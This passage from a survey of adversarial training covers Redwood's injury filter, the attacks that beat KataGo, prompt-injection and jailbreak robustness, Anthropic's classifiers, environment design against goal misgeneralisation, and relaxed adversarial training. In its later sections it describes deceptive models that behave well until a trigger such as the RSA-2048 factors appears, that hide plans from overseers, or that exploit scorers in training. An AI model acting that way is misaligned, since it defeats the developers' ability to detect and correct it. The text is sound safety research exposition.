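Adversarial training made failures harder to find deliberately. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original filter and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44 (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). Most examples that had fooled earlier filters did not fool later ones. Examples that fooled the final filter usually fooled the earlier filters too, which suggests that the training had removed old flaws without adding many new ones.

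### Is a doubling progress?

One critic of the project had hoped that failures would become many orders of magnitude harder to find, and argued that the first doubling of the time needed to find one is probably the easiest. Ten doublings would turn 13 minutes into more than nine days, but the experiment doesn't show that the other nine are achievable. A member of the team replied that the filter was still much harder to fool than most models, and that 4,900 examples are not many to learn from. The team expected larger models to learn more from each example.

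Later checks supported the critic. Using their own tool, the researchers took about 40 minutes to find a sentence that the final filter scored as safe, although it described a character's eyes exploding and his instant death. When they loosened the cut-off to 50%, the filter passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples they had held back from training, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The team suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks rather than what an injury is. Redwood eventually said that its first announcement had been too positive. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

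The researchers blamed some of their own choices. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so most training examples were borderline cases and few described obvious injuries. They had also retrained the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. The result is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training done well.

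The filter experiment is also weak evidence about deception. Ziegler connects its two tests to two ways a deceptive model might fail. The model might wait for a clear sign that training is over before misbehaving, and deliberate attacks are meant to find such failures. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that training would probably miss it, which is why the failure rate on ordinary text matters. But the filter's failures were mostly benign in Christiano's sense, because it had not understood that somebody was hurt. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but that would not show whether training can correct a model that understands the harm and misbehaves anyway.

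The project did show that an adversary can find failures at a much lower cost than random sampling. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original filter by random sampling would mean labelling about 30,000 excerpts, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Lack of understanding is a less obvious explanation for failures in Go, because the best programs play far better than people and learn by playing against an opponent from the start. An attacker can also make only legal moves. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that learned to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by exploiting its blind spots.

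The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and won 97% of games. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether a ring-shaped group of stones is safe from capture. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind much of this work, reports in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

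KataGo's ordinary play remains extremely strong. According to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional, became the first person to beat it in an official game. Shin had a two-stone head start and needed 290 moves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against attacks like the one on rings. KataGo's developer had already added the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. This stopped the original adversary completely. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved program.

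The second defence consisted of nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot.

The table shows how often new adversaries beat each defended program. Before each move, a Go program searches through possible continuations, and a larger search makes it stronger. About 64 search steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

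| Defended program | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (another adversary) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

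The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program when it searched 512 steps was nearly useless when it searched 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, adds that the adversary with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 program won only 27% of games when the program searched 65,536 steps. But the program still lost about a quarter of its games to a weak player, which is far from a guarantee.

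Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size and the stones inside it. A person who has learned to defend against one version can easily handle the others, but the programs had to learn each version almost separately. KataGo's developer thinks this is because rings rarely appear when the program plays itself, although a huge number of ring positions are possible.

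The 91% win rate came from an entirely different flaw. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, as if it could capture one back, when the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. It made this mistake even though it receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might make a program fully robust. But in the nine-round experiment, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computing as the extra training against them. They suggest faster searches, including the relaxed and latent forms of adversarial training, or training against a population of opponents with different styles. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

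### Larger language models

Language models pose a harder problem than Go because an attacker can write any text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness changes with model size across two families of models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as recognising spam, so it was clear when an attack had succeeded.

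Making a model larger did not reliably protect it from attack. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, an automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that answer harmful requests, the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

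Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took more computation. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

The protection also carried over to some attacks that the models had not trained on. Models trained against a strong attack resisted a weaker one. When Howe and colleagues changed the form of the attack moderately, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model kept much protection when they changed the attack a lot.

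Attackers can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues found that, for a model of any given size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training meant the attacker needed more compute to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. If, for example, the attacker's compute had to grow with the square root of the defender's, a developer who used 100 times as much for training would force attackers to use only ten times as much. Larger models took more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters, tested mostly on classification tasks. They also tested only one kind of defence, and companies usually combine several.

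### More time to think

A defender can use computing power to make a model more robust while it is running, as well as during training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation two of OpenAI's early reasoning models used before answering. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

Some tasks had clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker had written, or looking up an answer on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. On these tasks, more thinking usually made attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. A little thinking sometimes helped the attacker, probably because the model needs some thought to carry out the attacker's instructions. Extra thinking also improves a model's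 ordinary work, whereas many other defences make it worse.

Results were mixed for requests for harmful information. The attacker could often find a wording that did not clearly break the rules, and more thinking by the model did not eliminate this problem. Zaremba and colleagues give the example of a request about plagiarism, where even human judges may disagree about whether an answer gives general information or real help.

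They say that to respond safely under attack, a model needs to tell instructions apart from other text, have rules that cover the situation, know those rules, and apply them to inputs unlike its training data. More thinking helps only with applying the rules. It could help the coffee robot recognise an unusual vase, but not work out whether vases matter.

The effect resembles that of search in Go, where a larger search also weakened most attacks without any new training. But the defended programs still lost many games at 65,536 search steps, so extra computation doesn't always correct a misjudgement left by training.

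### Filters around the model

Companies also place separate filters around their models, as Redwood did. Anthropic calls its version "constitutional classifiers". According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company writes rules for which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable, then has language models generate many examples of both. One classifier trained on these examples checks what the user writes. Another checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the system.

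Checking answers separately from the conversation left a weakness, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues' theorems about filters don't cover defences of that kind.

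The new system cost a fortieth as much to run as a simpler version that applied the full classifier to every exchange. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, so at most that share was refused wrongly. Redwood's filter could reject half of what it saw because the writer could try again. A commercial filter has to reject far less, because a user with a legitimate question doesn't have that option.

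Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all eight harmful questions in a set, in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Nobody found one. If such testers had the same chance of success in every hour, this result would show with 95% confidence that they need at least 570 hours on average to succeed.

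That is impressive next to the 26 minutes it took to fool Redwood's filter, but the two tests defined failure very differently. Redwood counted any single injury as a failure, whereas here a method that got detailed answers to seven of the eight questions would not have counted as one. Human testers also don't represent every attacker. In Go, the blind spot went unnoticed through years of public play until researchers trained a program to look for one.

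In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse had improved.

### Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations

A filter blocks harmful output but doesn't change what the model tends to do. Developers also train models to behave well, hoping the good behaviour carries over to new situations.

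Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training data on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Their test placed the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. In one set of training examples, the model instead advised people who faced ethical dilemmas. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour on the test to nearly zero, even though they were quite unlike it. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and the reasons for them, also helped.

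Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought that the direct method worked. Redwood's filter may have failed in a similar way, by learning to recognise the contractors' attacks.

The experiment suggests that training on reasons can generalise further than training on examples of the failure itself, but it doesn't establish how far. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

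### Will capability bring robustness?

Many people in AI safety have assumed that robustness will improve by itself as systems become more capable. FAR.AI's 2023 essay explains the reasoning but expresses doubt about the conclusion. The argument is that current systems fail under attack partly because they are incompetent, and that a system that understood its task would have fewer weaknesses to exploit. On this view, Redwood's filter missed injuries because it was a small model that often misread the story.

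In several experiments, larger models or more computation improved robustness. Larger models in Howe and colleagues' experiments gained more robustness from each round of adversarial training and held up better against moderately different attacks. Reasoning models became harder to fool when they reasoned for longer, without special training. In image recognition, Zaremba and colleagues cite a project that scaled up adversarial training to a model with about a billion parameters. The model classified 71% of images correctly under attack, more than ten percentage points better than earlier work.

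However, the same model got 83.9% right when nobody was attacking it, and the attacker could make only very small changes to each image. Researchers at FAR.AI argue that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind average performance in this way. They also think that making a system robust may make it less capable, so the most capable system at any given time is likely to be one whose developers have not made it robust.

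KataGo is the clearest evidence that robustness lags behind capability. It was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it, and several rounds of targeted training did not remove the weakness. Go programs are narrow, and a more general system might understand a ring of stones as easily as a person does. Results for language models partly support this, but the models improved most when the rules were clear or the attack resembled something in training. Capability seems to help a model apply what it has learned to harder cases, but it seems to help less when training never settled what the model should do, or when an attacker can search for the one kind of case that training missed.

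In 2023 researchers at FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would be. They counted it as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller losses were still possible, such as an attacker always being able to trick an AI system into a somewhat worse deal. These were subjective guesses, made before the reasoning models and classifiers described above.

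The authors were less worried about attacks by outsiders than about the models that developers use to train or check other models. If one model scores another's answers during training, the second is rewarded for any answer that the first wrongly approves, so training becomes a search for the scorer's mistakes, even if nobody intends it to. A more capable scorer makes fewer mistakes, but the model it scores is also becoming more capable and may find the remaining ones faster. In Go, the search succeeded without a stronger player or equal resources. The adversary that beat the nine-round program in 81% of games was trained with less than 5% as much computing power as that program.

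## Can adversarially chosen training environments teach the intended goal?

The experimenters who improved the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in a few training levels already knew the agent's weakness. Developers who don't know what weakness to look for could instead let an adversary design their agent's training environments.

### Choosing levels by regret

Dennis and colleagues call this approach unsupervised environment design. Developers supply an environment with some features unspecified, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze. Each way of specifying those features is a level, and a program chooses which levels the agent trains on.

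The simplest way to choose training levels is at random, which is called domain randomisation. This seldom produces anything like a real maze, because randomly scattered blocks rarely form corridors. Adversaries that minimise the agent's reward tend to wall off the goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such adversaries in a maze, usually about 80% of the levels the adversaries kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random levels with the goal in a corner. Agents trained with these adversaries did not become competent on any kind of level.

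An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by building unsolvable levels, since every policy has zero regret there. To estimate regret without knowing the best possible reward, Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels and subtracts the main agent's reward from the antagonist's. If faster solutions earn more reward, this difference is largest on the easiest levels that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't, so the levels get harder as the main agent improves.

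Agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth they had not seen before in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On another maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Dennis and colleagues also prove that the main agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the main agent nor the adversary and antagonist together can do better by changing strategy. However, training may never reach such an equilibrium.

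### Levels where two goals part

The agents that failed in the labyrinth lacked skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether choosing training environments adversarially could also prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which a skilled agent pursues the wrong goal.

The main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". The two goals agree on a level if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. They disagree if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true reward. Rewards are totals for a whole level, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

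A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift increases the share of levels on which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because an agent that pursues the proxy goal is then rarely penalised in training but nearly always penalised in deployment.

### How a proxy goal survives ordinary training

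Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that ordinary training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. They first prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true reward there by more than βC.

To prove this, they construct a policy that always pursues the proxy goal and, on every parting level, does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing on agreeing levels and at most 1 on parting levels, so

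shortfall in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε,

shortfall in deployment > (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC.

Suppose ε = 0.01, α = 0.005, β = 1 and C = 0.8. The policy's shortfall in training is at most 0.005, half of what the developers tolerate. In deployment, where every level is a parting level, it loses more than 0.8 on average and so earns less than 0.2.

The theorem shows that ordinary training may accept such a policy. Whether training will find one depends on which policies are easiest to learn. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that training tends to pass through simple policies with high regret before it reaches complicated ones with low regret. They prove a version of this for an idealised learner and test the prediction on a network that learned to find cheese in a small grid.

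The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. The agent went through this corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was elsewhere in most episodes. If the cheese were almost always in the corner, the agent would gain little extra reward by moving past this stage and might well never do so.

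### Why low worst-case regret rules it out

By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best reward on every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy could then, in principle, act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε.

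In the example, this policy loses at most 0.01 in deployment. The corner-seeking policy doesn't qualify, because its regret is more than 0.8 on every parting level and the adversary needs to pick only one of them. The share of parting levels in the original training distribution, α, no longer matters.

The converse is also true. Any policy that stays within ε of the best reward on every possible distribution of levels has a worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible. Another training method might find such a policy, but no policy with a higher worst-case regret would be equally safe.

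The guarantee is weaker if the adversary is imperfect. If the levels it picks always have an average regret within δ of the worst, the agent's shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ, which is 0.06 when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. But if the adversary never picks the parting levels, δ could be more than 0.8, which leaves almost no guarantee.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze environments, each with its own proxy goal:

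| Environment | Goals agree | Goals part | Share of parting levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese usually elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is nearly always sensible when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

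The researchers varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0 and 1. They then tested the agents on parting levels. Ordinary training used domain randomisation, and two other methods used an adversary:

- Robust prioritised level replay stores random levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and trains the agent only on stored levels.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

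Each adversary used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate was the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level minus its current average reward there. The other estimate replaced the highest earned reward with the true maximum, which a program found by solving the level.

Both adversarial methods usually selected parting levels much more often than chance. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, they worked at an α of 1% with either estimate, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with the true maximum did best, working at every α above zero in all three environments. Level replay with the practical estimate was the least robust of the adversarial methods overall. Some agents also had blind spots, places where they failed to fetch the cheese.

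Runs with an adversary took roughly twice as much computing time as ordinary training, because the adversary had to try out levels before choosing them. But on the dish maze, ordinary training still did worse at low values of α after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods did after 200 million.

In the dish maze, the agent received six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low values of α. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to teach the wrong goal, but they had little effect on the adversarial methods.

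### When the adversary misjudges regret

In the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate of regret, which replaces the maximum possible score with the agent's best score so far. When chests are rare, a high reward is hard to earn by chance, so the agent's best score was often far below the maximum on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. For example, if the maximum is 2.9 (this environment doesn't scale rewards to 1) and an agent distracted by keys averages 1.8 with a best score of 1.9, its true regret is 1.1 but the estimate is only 0.1. The adversary then selects other levels for training.

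ACCEL suffered more from this error than level replay did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom let it follow the faulty estimates further. ACCEL coped well in the same maze when it used the true maximum. But calculating that maximum meant comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and chests, which only works in a very small world.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. A regret estimate based on the agent's best attempt misses these mazes if no attempt succeeds. Another common estimate gives high scores to mazes where the agent does better than it expected, which are nearly the opposite of the hard mazes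 the search is meant to find.

Their alternative uses the agent's predictions of future reward. If the prediction rises to 0.8 during an attempt and the agent then earns 0.1, the agent probably missed a chance to earn about 0.7 more. This estimate improved every method they tried it with. They also found that replay methods failed in larger mazes because random generation seldom produced the hard levels. They instead trained a program that builds each part of the maze as the agent reaches it, so that the program can learn which parts caused trouble.

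Mead and colleagues were trying to make agents more capable, and their method could either help or hinder the search for proxy goals. If a mouse expected a reward in the corner, as part of the CoinRun agent did near the end wall, and found no cheese there, the gap between expected and actual reward would mark the level as high-regret. However, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid unsolvable mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner will rarely solve a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so this rule could discard the levels that would correct it.

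*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) scores levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, so it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when the agent never succeeds. It may be a good guide for teaching skills, but choosing levels by learnability would also miss a level on which the agent always pursues the wrong goal.

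### What the agent cannot see

The second theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole level, which is rarely true outside small games. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent reaches a fork without knowing which branch leads to the goal. The correct branch gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. The agent can do no better than guess, for an average reward of 0, so its regret is 1 whatever it learns. The environment also contains ordinary mazes that the agent could learn to solve, with a reward of 0.9 for success and 0 for failure.

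Regret in the ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing the forks. The agent can then achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret without learning to solve an ordinary maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by adding a term for the difference between the unavoidable regret on the worst levels and on the deployment levels. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, this term is 1, which is more than the total reward available, so the guarantee places no limit on how badly the agent performs.

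Beukman and colleagues' solution is to train in stages. Once the agent can no longer improve on the forks, they fix its behaviour in every situation that could arise there and make the adversary choose from the remaining levels. They then repeat the process. This keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never worsens the limit on regret for the remaining levels, but continuing until the adversary has chosen every level is infeasible in practice.

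### The assumptions outside a maze

Developers can use Abdel Sadek and colleagues' approach without knowing the proxy goal in advance, but training must be able to include levels where the proxy and intended goals call for different behaviour, the reward must be right on those levels, and the adversary must be good at finding them. In the mazes, a program could put the cheese anywhere, and the reward was correct by definition.

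An agent in the open world has no such guarantee about its reward. If the developers' reward also gave the mouse points for reaching an empty corner, running there would cause no regret by that measure, and the adversary would have no reason to move the cheese. Such errors are most likely in rare situations that the developers didn't think about, which are the situations the adversary looks for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in those situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests minimising the worst-case regret over different assumptions about how closely the available reward matches the true one, but leaves this for future work.

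Finding a near-optimal adversary is difficult even if the other two conditions hold. In Go, a computer can generate any legal position and the rules determine who won, yet the adversaries in the nine-round experiment missed weaknesses that a later one exploited. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable systems will also make better adversaries. That would help if the adversary's ability to find parting levels grew faster than the number of ways the agent could go wrong, but nobody has shown that it does.

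Even if all three conditions hold, a small regret isn't necessarily safe. A regret of 0.01 could mean that an agent is always slightly slow, or that it loses everything in 1% of its attempts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible one can't distinguish these cases. They propose two other reference points: the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the usually much lower value of a world that has nothing to do with human preferences. The further an agent moves the world from the first value towards the second, the more catastrophic its performance.

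Adversarial training can sometimes teach the intended goal even when the training distribution contains only a narrow range of levels where that goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, or none. In one experiment, the cheese appeared only in a limited region around the corner during training. Some agents trained with an adversary still learned to fetch it from anywhere in the maze, while ordinary training did badly regardless of the region's size. In another experiment, ACCEL succeeded even though the original training distribution had no such levels, because its edits could move the cheese. The developers had let the adversary change the cheese's position, though they had not specified that the corner was a proxy goal.

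For an open-world agent, the developers may not know which features to make adjustable. If the simulator for the coffee robot has no vases, the adversary can't put one on the counter. An agent that can tell simulations from reality poses a similar problem, because it could have zero regret on every level the adversary builds and still pursue a different goal once deployed.

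## Can training remove failures whose triggering input nobody can produce?

Suppose a language model behaves well unless its prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring challenge. The model can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but testers can't write the trigger because nobody has published the factorisation. An adversary searching for bad inputs won't find it either, so adversarial training never penalises the behaviour. If someone publishes the factors years later, they may appear in the deployed model's prompts.

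Christiano came up with this example, and nobody can yet compute the factors. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far has 896 bits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its factors, which were found with Claude on September 19, 2026. This was the second record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers RSA-2048 too hard for non-quantum computers. That could change. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery that affects encryption algorithms now in use, but declined to say which ones, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

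Hubinger (2019) points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that the problem arises whenever a trigger is easier to recognise than to produce, so it isn't limited to factoring. For example, a model could wait for evidence that the year is 2030. Testers can type a false date, but they can't write that year's news. A model could even wait for something that might not exist, such as Hubinger's example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found when he wrote.

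### Describing an input instead of writing it

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe a dangerous input without producing it. This description, called a pseudo-input, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" for the factoring trigger. An overseer who can inspect the model then estimates how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably on such an input.

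Christiano wants a standard of acceptable behaviour to meet two conditions. Developers can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour does not make a hard task much harder. The standard allows honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting, but it might rule out deceiving people or resisting correction.

He also sets two conditions for pseudo-inputs, and meeting one can make the other harder to meet. It must be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model fails on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily. An adversary that could propose "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" would defeat every model, including harmless ones. But if the rules allow only narrow descriptions, the adversary may be unable to describe the real trigger.

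In the simplest version, the overseer gives a yes-or-no verdict on the adversary's pseudo-input, and the model receives a penalty of 1 or 0. This treats a far-fetched situation as seriously as a likely one, so Hubinger replaces the verdict with a product of two probabilities:

penalty = Pr(an input fits α) × Pr(M behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α).

Here M is the model, α is the pseudo-input, and the overseer estimates both probabilities for the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Hubinger also gives a version for a deployment as a whole. If the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the factors will appear at some point during deployment, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.09. The pseudo-input "an input in Welsh" is almost certain to appear, but if the chance of misbehaviour is only 0.1%, the penalty is about 0.001, so the adversary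 should propose the factors instead.

If the estimates are accurate, the product is the chance that an input both fits α and makes the model misbehave, so it can't exceed the model's total chance of misbehaving. The adversary could make the two equal by proposing "any input at all" as α, but that would give the overseer no help in finding the misbehaviour, whereas a good pseudo-input narrows the search.

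### What the overseer has to know

In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, which in the simplest case means a person who can consult the model. The scheme works only if four things are true:

- When the overseer estimates that the risk is low, it really is low.
- For any model that is too risky, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
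- Training can find a model that the overseer can confidently judge to be safe.

The overseer can meet these conditions without seeing the factors. It only needs to know whether the model would react to them, and a model can't react to factors it can't recognise.

Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. An overseer who doesn't understand a model should be uncertain about it, and that uncertainty is enough to reject a bad model but not to approve a good one. Suppose the developers accept a penalty of at most 0.001, and the overseer can't tell what a harmless model would do with the factors. If the overseer therefore puts the chance of misbehaviour at 30%, and the chance that the factors turn up is still 10%, the penalty is 0.03 and the harmless model is rejected.

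The overseer can approve a good model only if it knows more about the model than the model itself does, at least on the questions that matter for safety. These include what the model believes about the world, which features of a situation most influence its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can create, and what goal it pursues if it searches over possible plans. Developers could try to gain this knowledge by inspecting the trained network, rewarding transparency during training, or designing a network that is easier to interpret. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without some method of this kind.

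One possibility is to build the model in separate parts, so that the overseer can check its objective directly. Another is to train a model that only predicts and has no objective. A commenter doubted that prediction could be so passive. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, for example, a very accurate model might have to work out whether the company's engineers had solved some technical problem, and that could require it to run a powerful search.

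An overseer built from the model might share the model's faults. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developers already trust as the overseer, and checking new versions before they become able to deceive it. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, the developers can search back through the saved versions for the point where the behaviour began and retrain from just before then.

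### Proposing a trigger and recognising one

With pseudo-inputs, the adversary doesn't have to factor RSA-2048, but it still has to think of RSA-2048 as a possible trigger. One critic of the scheme compared this to the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The adversary has to propose the dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it occurs. Before then, the model might not even represent the fact that the situation would make it misbehave.

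According to the critic, Hubinger replied by separating two cases. In the first, a model plans to misbehave when it sees the factors. The model has already thought of the trigger, so the adversary doesn't have to invent it if the overseer can read the plan. In the second, a model behaves well only because it hasn't thought about its situation for long enough or lacks some information. It has no plan to read, so the overseer has to predict how more thought or information would change it. The critic wasn't sure that these two cases cover everything, and the reply depends on the overseer being able to read a plan that the model has reason to hide.

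The penalty itself could also teach a model to hide its faults, because training rewards any model that satisfies the overseer, including one that only looks acceptable. Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns, but replies that the overseer only has to work on models that aren't yet deceptive, because the aim is to prevent deception from developing. Training may happen upon the overseer's mistakes, but a model that isn't yet deceptive doesn't search for them. He hopes to solve this easier problem by having the overseer enforce some simple property that rules out deception. His reply doesn't help with a model that is already deceptive when the training begins.

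### Machinery that already runs in training

Christiano argues that a malign failure must reuse machinery that already runs during training. If so, an examiner can watch that machinery, which offers some hope of finding a trigger without guessing it.

He illustrates this with aliens who simulate human evolution to breed mathematicians. They take people out of the simulation and set them problems. After a few generations of selection, everyone left solves whatever they are given, so tests of behaviour suggest they always will. An alien who could read their minds might find that they solve the problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

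For the factoring trigger, the argument implies that a model trained only on inputs without the factors could not have a separate skill for responding to them. If the model plans to wait for the factors, it should also do the reasoning behind that plan on ordinary prompts. For instance, the examiner might see it consider whether it is still in training.

One critic restated the argument as a conjecture that an agent too far from its training data to stay aligned will also be too far from it to act intelligently. The critic doubted this because a network could have parts that are good at particular tasks, and those parts could still receive familiar inputs when the agent as a whole is in a strange situation. An agent trained to fight in one army might defect to another and fight just as well. In CoinRun, a small example of the same thing, the agent ran past the coin but kept its skills.

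A defender of Christiano's argument rejected the restatement, arguing that the machinery does the same thing in deployment as in training but isn't guaranteed to still serve the intended goal. Christiano also said he wasn't assuming that models fail to generalise. His claim is therefore weaker than the conjecture, and CoinRun doesn't refute it.

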